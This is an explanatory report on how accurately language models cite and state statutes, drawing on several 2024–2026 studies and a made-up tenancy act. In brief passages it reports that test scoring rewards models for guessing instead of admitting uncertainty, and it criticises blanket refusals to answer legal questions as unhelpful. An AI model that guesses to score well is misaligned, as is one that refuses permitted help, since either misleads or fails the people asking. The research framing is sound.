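# How faithfully language models answer citizens' questions about legislation

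## What counts as a faithful answer about a law?

People ask chatbots legal questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, how long they have to appeal, or whether a resignation shouted at a manager counts. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes Americans without lawyers turning to chatbots for problems such as eviction, medical malpractice and debt. The language models behind these chatbots often answer correctly, but they can also misstate a law, leave out an exception or cite a section that no legislature enacted.

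A provision is a section, article or paragraph of a statute. An answer is faithful to the law when the provisions in force that govern the question support every legal statement in the answer, and when the answer leaves out no condition or exception that would change the result. The text in force is the wording that applied on the day that matters for the question, such as the day a tenancy ended, and it may differ from today's wording. Omissions matter because an answer can give a person the wrong result even if every sentence in it is true.

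### How a statute is built

In United States federal law the basic unit is the section, which should contain, as nearly as possible, a single proposition. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the lawyers who help the House of Representatives write bills, lists the levels below it: subsection (a), paragraph (1), subparagraph (A), clause (i), subclause (I). Law Wales, an official guide to Welsh law, gives the order in Acts of the British and Welsh parliaments as section 1, subsection (1), paragraph (a). So "(a)" marks a subsection in a US federal law but a paragraph in a British or Welsh Act, and a reference that drops or swaps a level points to a different rule.

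House drafters usually start from a template that puts the general rule first, followed by exceptions, special rules for people or things that need different treatment, transitional rules, definitions and an effective date. Someone who reads only the general rule gets the main message but doesn't learn whom it leaves out. Definitions need the same care, because drafters use "means" for a closed list and "includes" for an open one. A motorcycle is excluded if "vehicle" means a car or a van, but may be covered if "vehicle" includes a car or a van.

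Provisions also depend on one another. A section may take a definition from the front of the Act or be subject to a later section. One provision can also modify another without changing its wording, as the *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation* explains for British statutes. Someone who reads only the modified section then sees accurate, current wording but misunderstands the rule.

Statutes change, and official publishers need time to catch up. Of the 1,031 Acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 567 (55%) amended or repealed an existing law, according to *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of how well models answer questions of Thai law. Britain's National Archives, which runs the official statute website, aims to work amendments into the text within three months of their taking effect, according to the site's *Frequently Asked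 Questions (FAQs)*. Until then a notice lists the outstanding changes, and a program that copies the provision without the notice may give an out-of-date rule. American numbering can also cause confusion because one provision can have two correct numbers. Section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, for example, is also section 2612 of title 29 in the United States Code.

A Thai case shows that the right answer can depend on the date of the legal text. An insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 wording then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the 1999 text reached the court's result, but when it was given today's text of the same section, its answer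 put the sister first in line.

Overlooking an exception can be just as harmful. In *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) imagine a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days would cite a real rule on the right topic, but a person who read it on day 40 could give up an appeal they still had time to file.

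Citizens' questions often leave out the fact that triggers an exception. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the lay people were worse at reporting the details that mattered legally. Someone who does not know that an exception exists has no reason to mention the letter or date it depends on.

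### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next, and the model composes its answer piece by piece from those estimates. It does not store the statute book as pages it can look up. Legal citations have a regular form (an Act, a year, a section, a subsection), so the model reproduces that form fluently. But the numbers follow no such pattern, so the subject of tenancy deposits, for example, gives no clue whether the right section is 12 or 21.

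The same is true of birthdays, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses as the central example in its explanation of plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their argument links producing true statements to recognising them. Take all plausible statements of some kind, and let V be the set of valid ones and E the set of errors. Now use the model as a classifier: label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and try this on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong labels and err for the share of false statements the model produces by itself. Then

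err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a calibration error, which is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones. In a related result, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

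Section numbers look like the same kind of fact, although Kalai and colleagues did not test statutes. By this reasoning, a model should be fairly reliable on the section number of a famous provision, which thousands of documents repeat, but not on one from a little-cited housing Act.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or to say that the available text does not settle the question. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up rewarding guessing.

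All this concerns answering from memory, when the model has only what it learned in training. The model can also be given texts to consult, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, compares to an open-book exam. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of texts and passes what it finds to the model before the model answers. With a search tool, the model can run searches itself, once or many times. Either way, the model has wording to work from, and the questions become whether it is the right wording and whether the answer sticks to it.

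### Model size, and why an organisation might run its own

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count measures the model's size, and so indicates how much memory and computation it needs. Larger models generally answer better, but parameter count doesn't measure accuracy. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes.

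Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a chatbot for Portuguese public services on their own machines and measured how model size affects response time. With ten data-centre graphics processors and 100 simultaneous users, they timed how long each model took to produce 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). For 95% of requests, the 8-billion-parameter model took at most 1.5 seconds and the 70-billion-parameter model at most 30.

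A small local model has downloadable weights (parameter values) and up to about 20 billion parameters, and runs on an organisation's own hardware or a personal device. The definition includes a number because Branco and colleagues also call their 70-billion-parameter model small. Laptops and phones can currently run models with a few billion parameters, according to *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on making such models more reliable. A 9-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer graphics card, and *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tests a model of that size for deciding which passages a government agency may withhold from the public.

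That last case shows the most pressing reason to run a model in-house, which is that sending uncleared government documents to an outside cloud service is often legally or politically impossible. Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan (2026), in *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning*, had the same problem with a legal assistant for clients whose data may not leave their own infrastructure. Branco and colleagues give dependence on suppliers as another reason. A handful of foreign companies provide most government chatbots, and a company or its government could cut off the service in a political conflict.

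Cost is a weaker argument against cloud models than it first appears. *HARISSA* gives the price of a leading cloud model as $50 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents. A housing office that gets 10,000 questions a year would spend $250, far less than the price of a server, though long intermediate reasoning and heavy traffic raise the cost.

### A made-up deposit law

The following provisions come from an imaginary Tenancy Act, which has only 20 sections so that the possible faults are easier to see.

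> Section 2. "End of the tenancy" means the day on which the tenant returns the keys.
>
> Section 9. A landlord shall give the tenant 14 days' written notice before inspecting the home.
>
> Section 12. (1) A landlord shall return the deposit within 14 days after the end of the tenancy.
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to any sum that the landlord deducts for damage or unpaid rent, if the landlord gives the tenant written notice of the deductions within those 14 days.

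Until 31 December 2024 the period in section 12(1) was 28 days.

A tenant returned the keys on 1 March 2026. On 20 March the tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord must now pay back the €900 deposit. The tenant does not mention a letter of 10 March, in which the landlord deducted the whole €900 for a ruined floor.

A faithful answer could be: "Section 12(1) gave the landlord 14 days from the day you returned the keys to return your deposit, so it was due by 15 March. However, section 12(2) lets the landlord keep any sum for damage or unpaid rent that was listed in a written notice given to you by that date. Did you get such a notice? If not, the full €900 is overdue." This answer is correct whether or not the notice exists, and it prompts the tenant to look for one.

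| Faulty answer | Fault | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| "The landlord has 21 days, under section 12(1)." | Misstated provision: a real section with the wrong number of days | Believes the deadline is 22 March |
| "The 14 days are over, so the landlord owes you €900 under section 12(1)." | Missing exception | Demands money the landlord may lawfully keep |
| "Under section 47 you can claim three times the deposit." | Invented citation: the Act ends at section 20 | Demands €2,700 under a law that does not exist |
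| "The landlord had 14 days, under section 9." | Misgrounded citation: a real section that does not support the statement | Has the right period and a reference that collapses when the landlord checks it |
| "The landlord has 28 days, under section 12(1)." | Repealed wording | Believes the deadline is 29 March |

The answer that leaves out the exception is the hardest to catch. It gives the right period and section number, and a tenant who looked up section 12(1) would find it confirmed. The answer that cites section 9 would also pass a quick check, since that section contains the words "14 days" and "written notice".

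Tenants' questions can also contain errors. "Since the landlord has 28 days, what can I do on day 29?" is a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue about the law. A faithful answer has to correct the 28-day period before explaining what the tenant can do on day 29.

To count faults, researchers break an answer into claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong or unsupported. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. The two rates can be very different for the same system. If 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 40 of the answers have a single wrong claim, the claim-level rate is 4% and the answer-level rate is 40%.

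### How researchers classify the same faults

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, offer one of the most detailed classifications. They wrote it for legal agents, models that work through a question in several steps with search tools, and tested it on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. It has 27 types of error, 19 of which concern legal content. Four of those deal with the authority an answer cites:

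- Source fabrication covers laws and cases that do not exist. Their example is a reference to Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles. Section 47 of the Tenancy Act belongs here.
- Citation–content misapplication covers a real source that does not apply, or whose content the answer gets wrong, as when an answer relies on section 9 for the return of a deposit.
- Hierarchy error means confusing the rank of sources. An answer that let a city's housing leaflet override section 12 would commit it.
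- Granularity error means the right article and the wrong paragraph, such as section 12(2) as the source of the 14-day duty.

The missing exception falls under a separate heading, exception omission, which Zhou and colleagues apply only when the exception decides the outcome. Otherwise every short answer would fail for leaving out some exception irrelevant to the person asking. The 21-day answer fits their category of element misstatement, because it gives the right rule with one condition wrong. They have no category for repealed wording, which would have to go under misapplied content. Taranukhin and Shwartz list it separately, as a failure of "temporality", which seems the better choice given how fast the law changes in the Thai figures.

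The classification also showed that agents can reach a correct answer while making legal errors. Zhou and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question with a fixed answer, and on average 68% of those runs contained at least one error of legal content. The figure does not carry over to everyday questions, because they had kept only fixed-answer questions that six models had failed on every attempt, and they checked the agents' intermediate steps, which a citizen would never see. The grader was also a language model, or LLM judge, whose decisions matched those of human experts about 87% of the time. Even with generous allowance for these limitations, a test that marks only the final answer will miss many legal errors.

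### Faithful, grounded and helpful

"Grounded" has two meanings in this literature. Magesh and colleagues use it in the legal sense, for an answer supported by valid references to the governing law. Computer scientists mean only that the answer agrees with the text the system received, even if that was the wrong text. The second meaning is more useful for finding faults because it separates search failures from model failures.

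Suppose the search returns the Tenancy Act as it stood in 2024, and the model correctly reports its 28-day period, which has since changed. The answer is fully grounded in the retrieved text but false. Magesh and colleagues found a real example in LexisNexis's research tool in 2024. The tool answered a question on abortion law with a legal test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a real case that described the old test and had not itself been overturned.

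Conversely, a model with no documents may give the 14-day rule, the starting date and the exception correctly from memory. That answer is faithful but not grounded in any source, so the tenant can tell it from the 28-day answer only by finding the Act.

A helpful answer gives the person what they need to act, which a faithful answer may not do. "I cannot give legal advice; please consult a lawyer" contains no false statement about the law but doesn't help the tenant. Section 12 quoted word for word is faithful and grounded, but a tenant may not see that a letter about a floor counts as "written notice of the deductions". At the other extreme, a polished demand letter under section 47 would look like the most helpful reply. Taranukhin and Shwartz reject blanket refusal because it is unhelpful. They would have a system answer the part that the law supports, state the condition on which the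 rest depends, and ask for the missing fact.

Many evaluations combine these properties into one score. Branco and colleagues had a model rate, from 0 to 5, how closely each answer matched the meaning of a reference passage from the government's website. This score doesn't show whether an answer was marked down for a false statement, a missing exception or a refusal. An answer that omitted only the words "unless the landlord gives notice" might lose few points.

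The most helpful answers can also be legal advice, which most American states reserve for licensed lawyers. The Illinois Courts define legal information for their staff as neutral, factual information about the law and the legal process, and legal advice as guidance on a person's rights and obligations in light of their own circumstances. Reciting section 12 is information, but telling this tenant that the €900 is overdue is advice. Escher and colleagues put situations from 65 court cases on unlicensed legal practice to 23 models and judged that 58.4% of the responses gave legal advice. They wrote the prompts to draw out such advice, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations, but newer models gave advice more often than older ones and referred people to lawyers less often.

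## How often do models invent or misstate provisions when they answer from memory?

In a November 2026 test on Thai law, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with no documents to consult, cited sections of statutes 6,157 times and invented none of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model with downloadable weights, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Checking only for invented sections misses other errors, and researchers who compared answers with the correct provisions found many more, with far more on little-known laws than on famous ones.

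### Does the cited section exist?

The Thai figures come from NitiBench+, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues built from 1,670 cases from the Supreme Court, the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Administrative Court, in 17 fields from family law to state contracts. For each case, a language model extracted the facts, the questions, and the court's verdict and reasoning word for word from the judgment. Human annotators then checked every item against the original. The tested model gets the facts, the questions and the date of the decision, and must reach a verdict, justify it and name the sections it relies on.

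The researchers keep 500 of the cases secret, 29 or 30 from each field, so that developers cannot train on them. They tested 33 models on these cases in three ways: from memory, with a search tool, and with a prompt containing the sections the court used. Thirteen models are available only through a provider's service, and the other 20 have downloadable weights.

A program then looked up every cited section in a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. It counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section. It left out citations that could not be checked against the collection, such as those to ministerial regulations. Because the lookup does not rely on an LLM judge, its results are more reliable than most in this field.

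The table shows some of the results for models answering from memory. The score is the average mark for the whole answer, from 0 to 10, on the scale Thai bar examiners use.

| Model | Developer | Cited sections that do not exist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0 of 6,157 | 7.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 of 4,940 | 7.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 3 of 3,995 | 6.64 |
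| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1 of 3,692 | 6.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 0.2% | 5.36 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 14.9% | 3.08 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | OpenThaiGPT | 23.8% | 0.95 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 44.3% | 1.15 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Nvidia | 53.0% | 1.23 |

Claude Fable 5.1 invented no sections in 6,157 citations. This does not prove that it never invents one, but such a result would be unlikely if its true rate were much above 0.05%.

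Size does not fully explain the ranking. OpenThaiGPT, with 8 billion parameters, invented a smaller share of its citations than the two Nemotron models, which have about 30 billion. Training on legal text helped only a little, and Z.ai's legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash still invented 11.1% of its citations.

The 33 models produced 19,815 invented citations. Of these, 16,209 were to laws that are not in the statute book, and 3,606 were to non-existent sections of real laws. The two Nemotron models produced most of the non-existent laws. Weak models often make up a whole Act. For example, one might send the tenant with the €900 deposit to section 12 of a non-existent "Deposit Protection Act". This is easier to catch than a made-up section of the real Tenancy Act, because a search for the Act's name finds nothing, whereas checking the section requires opening the Act.

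### Is it the right section?

An answer can cite a real section that is the wrong one, like section 9 in the deposit example, or misstate what a section says. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats this as the central problem. It argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, and that tests should check whether the source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

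Looking a section up in the statute book cannot settle that. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore also compared the sections each model cited with the sections the court had relied on. They used a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that the court also relied on) with recall (the share of the court's sections that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

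Low precision or low recall lowers F1. In the case of the sister who claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund, the court relied on sections 24, 77 and 77 quater of the Social Security Act. If a model cited sections 24 and 77 quater and two provisions the court did not rely on, its precision would be 2/4, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.57.

When answering from memory, the proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, except Z.ai's legal model, which scored 0.12. Among the models with downloadable weights, the best five scored between 0.21 and 0.33, and the rest scored 0.16 or lower. Four 8-billion-parameter models with extra training on Thai text cited the court's sections for only 2% to 15% of the questions.

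A model loses F1 points both for missing sections that the court relied on and for citing sections that it did not need, even relevant ones, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 40% of the citations were wrong. An extra relevant section would do a citizen little harm. Missing sections are more worrying, since one of them may contain the exception that decided the case.

Three LLM judges mark each whole answer against the court's verdict and reasoning, and the researchers take the median. An answer with the wrong verdict can get at most 4 points, and a 7 or 8 means the verdict is right and the reasoning is good. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.40 from memory, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best model with downloadable weights, averaged 3.92.

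The cases are harder than most questions citizens ask, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose disputes in which the court had applied at least three substantive provisions. They also used Claude models to select the cases and prepare the items, and one of the three judges was an older Claude model, so small differences between the leading models deserve little weight. Neither the difficulty of the cases nor the use of Claude models affects the count of invented sections much. However, the researchers did not count how often a model cited the right section but misstated what it provides.

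### The same questions about two privacy laws

Models remember some laws much better than others. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Both regulate consent, data breaches and transfers of data abroad, but the GDPR appears in an enormous amount of web text, while the Saudi law is only a few years old.

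Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and asked every question in both Arabic and English. For each law, 24 questions asked which article governs a given matter. Another 18 asked the model to confirm or reject a pairing of article and subject, and nine of these had a false premise. The last 18 were trap questions, for which no article was the right answer. The models could always reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure, so they never had to guess. Alrajeh ran the tests in July 2026 on three models that anyone could use for free.

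| Model | All questions, GDPR | All questions, Saudi law | Right article named, GDPR | Right article named, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 89% | 29% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 91% | 32% | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 46% | 100% | 40% |

The Saudi law has 42 articles in force, so guessing at random would give the right one about 2% of the time. GPT-OSS gave the right one 7% of the time, which is little better.

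The wrong answers looked plausible. On the answerable Saudi questions, four in ten wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one. The models also wrongly cited some articles repeatedly, including Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times. Alrajeh calls all such answers fabrications, but many are misgrounded citations, which the lookup used for Thai law would have accepted.

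The correct reply to a trap is that no article applies, and the models gave it 89% of the time for the GDPR and 50% of the time for the Saudi law. Some traps asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. None does, because the deadline is in the regulations that implement the law, but the models named an article in six of nine responses to traps of this kind. Alrajeh also asked about Article 32, which a later amendment had repealed, and in two of four responses the models described its supposed content. Both samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but the errors show a risk for citizens, whose rights often depend on regulations as well as Acts.

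The models accepted the false premise in 19% of 52 responses and rejected it in 63%. They also had trouble recognising correct statements, confirming only 58% of the true pairings. Their stated confidence did not help identify wrong citations, since it was 0.8 or higher out of 1 for 91% of them.

Alrajeh attributes the gap between the two laws to how much text about each one the models saw in training. The models' handling of Arabic doesn't explain the gap, because each question had the same right answer in both languages and asking in English made no consistent difference. Nemotron did slightly better in English (63% against 58%), and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic (64% against 55%). The difference must then lie in the laws, and thin coverage in training is the most likely cause. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors on facts that appear rarely in the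 training text.

This remains an inference, because Alrajeh had no access to the training data. Saudi Arabia has also amended its law, so some of the training text may describe an earlier version. Usage limits on the free services cut the 720 planned responses to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. The difference in results between the laws is large enough to hold despite the smaller sample, but the figures for Gemini are rough.

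These free models are weaker than the best ones. Claude Fable 5.1 did well from memory on Thai law, which probably also gets far less coverage than the GDPR. This suggests the strongest models can remember even laws that get less coverage, although nobody tested them on the Saudi questions.

### The same problem in three cities

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) examined how often three models misstate provisions. The researchers took 100 problems that people had posted on a legal-advice forum on Reddit, about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They removed every detail that gave away the location and asked each model to solve each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a law and summarise the passage they cited. Two of the researchers, both lawyers, then looked up each cited passage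 and compared it with the summary.

| Place | Responses with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

A minor error could be a slightly wrong reference. For Los Angeles, one model correctly reported that a landlord must return a deposit within 21 days but cited the wrong subsection of the California Civil Code. For Sydney, a model answered a question about a defendant who flees before trial by citing a real section as one that lets the court order an arrest, but that section is about offenders who apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole.

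Only 0.5% of the 900 responses named a law that did not exist. A check for made-up laws would have passed almost all of them, including the hundreds with a wrong summary or section.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from late 2024. These are two years and several generations old, so the percentages do not describe today's chatbots. The order of the cities is more likely to hold, because it fits the Saudi result. Curran and colleagues also suspect that training data cause the differences between cities, and the Australian responses partly support this. Among responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, 39% contained an error. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state around Sydney, 32 times and got it wrong every time. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million,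 so people have probably written much more about Californian law. The researchers could not test this explanation directly either.

Across the three cities, housing had the highest error rate of any subject, at 65%. A tenant in Sydney asking about a deposit was therefore among the most likely to get a wrong answer.

Curran and colleagues also put each question to each model ten times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89). Agreement between repeated answers thus predicted errors much better than stated confidence did in the Saudi study.

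### Court decisions

Some widely quoted figures on legal errors concern court decisions, not statutes. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested public chatbots on American case law in *Large Legal Fictions*. Lou and Shin report that the error rates on questions about federal court cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, an early open model from Meta.

In one task, the model had to state the main holding of a case given only its reference and year. Dahl and colleagues labelled these answers by asking the model twice and checking whether the two answers agreed. This method misses any error that the model repeats, so it gives a minimum error rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the answers by hand. The original labels counted 115 of them as sound, but after the check only 42 were. The sample over-represented answers labelled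 sound.

Liu and colleagues also ran their own test of whether newer models invent fewer cases. They tested eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They used 92 prompts to have the models draft court documents, then checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed, or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

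Those rates are per claim. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented case at the lower rate, and about a 50% chance at the higher rate.

The reason for the rise is unclear. Newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which gives them more chances to go wrong. But GPT-4o cited the most varied and least famous cases and had the lowest rate, so obscure cases cannot be the whole explanation. The prompts also lean towards difficult material, because Liu and colleagues reconstructed them from real court filings that contained invented citations. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the test does not cover its successors.

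Results for court decisions may not carry over to statutes. Courts issue far more decisions than parliaments pass Acts, and most decisions appear rarely in the training text, whereas a much-used section of an Act appears in textbooks, leaflets and many judgments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents in the models' exam answers as false or misquoted, against 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, since the models made fewer errors when the prompt included legal provisions.

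Case law and statutes are also numbered differently, which makes invented statute citations harder to detect. An American case citation joins a name to a volume and page. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with a volume and page that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, and the mismatch showed that the citation was false. Sections of a statute run in sequence and have no names to check the numbers against. In the Saudi law, all but one of the numbers from 1 to 43 belong to an article in force, so a model that guesses a number in that range will usually match one of them. A model can therefore recall a statute as poorly as it recalls case law and still appear to invent far less.

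## How much does it help to give the model the text of the law?

Models answer questions about a statute more accurately when they are given its text than when they rely on training alone. In one controlled experiment, supplying the right provisions cut the share of false legal references by between 11% and 71%, depending on the model. In practice, a system must also find those provisions itself. Three commercial tools that did so in 2024 still gave false or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions.

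### When the right provisions are already in the prompt

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* is the controlled experiment on this question. Three models answered the same 21 essay questions under three conditions: with the question alone, with past questions and sample answers added, and with those examples plus the relevant articles of law, which a legally trained researcher had picked out by hand. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched nothing real, or if a quotation contradicted its source.

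| Model | Question only | With examples | With examples and the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Giving o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, both examples and the text of the law lowered its share of false mentions by 11.9 percentage points. Examples alone lowered it by 3.9 points, which could be chance with so few questions, and Claude 3 Opus did worse with examples. Adding the law lowered the share by another 8 points for o3 and by 12.5 for Claude. The study didn't test the law without examples, so these figures show only how much the law helps a model that already has them.

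The figures probably understate the effect on provisions because they also count false precedents, and the researchers supplied no precedents. GPT-4o had little room to improve because it mentioned only 103 laws and precedents when it saw just the questions, compared with 681 for o3.

Supplying the law improved the answers as a whole much less. Law professors marked them out of 100, and adding the law raised the average from 29.4 to 30.5 for o3, from 16.8 to 17.6 for GPT-4o and from 30.4 to 37.1 for Claude. One possible reason is that the models still applied the law poorly to the facts. The professors complained about this in 10 of the 32 answers they commented on without the law and 10 of 36 with it, while complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 to 6. All three models are now old, and newer ones may apply the law better.

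### How a retrieval system finds the provisions

When a tenant types a question into a chatbot, a RAG system has to find the right articles without a researcher's help. It does this in a series of steps, and an error at any step can make the answer wrong, as the example of the imaginary Tenancy Act shows.

The system divides the law into passages (chunks) because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and tends to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words. If the cut falls between section 12(1) and section 12(2), the search may return the 14-day rule without the exception for deductions, and the model will tell the tenant that the landlord owes €900. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system for labour law, reports that fixed-length cutting routinely separates a rule from the conditions that qualify it.

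Letting a language model choose where to split the text doesn't solve this. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) gives an example from section 112 of the German Civil Code. If a guardian, with the family court's approval, authorises a minor to run a business, the minor may make any contract the business requires. The next sentence excludes contracts for which the guardian would need the court's approval. The language model split the text between these two sentences.

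Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of dividing and indexing the Code's 2,455 sections, using 525 questions in everyday language. One concerned a woman who had moved out of a Frankfurt flat and, after a change of landlord, had trouble getting her deposit back. For each question, they measured the share of governing sections that appeared in the first ten results. Cutting by subsection scored 47% and cutting by section 46%, while fixed-length cuts and cuts chosen by a language model did worst. Even the best method missed more than half. A system can also search by subsection and then give the model the whole section, which would keep section 12(2) beside section 12(1).

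A section kept whole can still depend on definitions and provisions elsewhere in the law. Section 12 counts the 14 days from "the end of the tenancy", which section 2 defines as the day the tenant returns the keys. Without section 2, a model might count from the last day of the lease. In German law, rules about a "consumer" likewise depend on a definition in section 13 that they need not mention, and section 437 lists a buyer's remedies largely by pointing to other sections. None of the 21 methods followed such references. In a Polish example from *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paragraph makes a fire service chief the disciplinary superior of firefighters on loan to civilian bodies, but identifies that chief only by reference to another article. A system can fix this by adding the text of the referenced provision when it builds the index, an approach that *StrucChunk* (2026) covers.

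**Searching.** Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the question that appears in a passage:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length. The constant k limits the reward for repetition, and b limits the advantage of long passages. IDF measures how rare the word is, and equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) when n of the N passages contain the word. Suppose each of the Act's 20 sections is one passage, and 15 mention "landlord" while two mention "deposit". The IDF is then 0.30 for "landlord" and 2.13 for "deposit", so a match on "deposit" counts about seven times as much.

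Keyword search works well when a tenant writes "deposit". But if the tenant writes "my landlord won't give me my money back", the only word that matches section 12 is "landlord", which also appears in section 9 on inspections.

Vector search is meant to solve this problem. A model converts the question and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system returns the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's, so "money back" can lead to "return the deposit". But a passage can be similar in meaning to the question without being legally relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. Versions of the same provision are even harder to tell apart. The old section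 12(1) differs from the current one only in having 28 days instead of 14, so both kinds of search would score the two versions almost equally.

The system ranks passages by their similarity to the question and keeps only the best matches. Prior and colleagues retrieved 100 pieces, credited their scores to the sections they came from and kept the ten highest-scoring sections. If section 2 of the Tenancy Act came eleventh, the model would not receive it. Keeping more passages lowers that risk but gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse. Ranking by similarity also ignores legal weight. The GDPR's 173 recitals explain its articles and may match a question better than the articles do, but the binding obligations are in the articles.

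A program then combines the chosen passages and the question into a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. Passages can lose important information here, such as the name of the Act or the date when the wording applied. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, LexisNexis's tool described a case about tax court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the excerpt may not have shown what the case was about, or that the model ignored that information.

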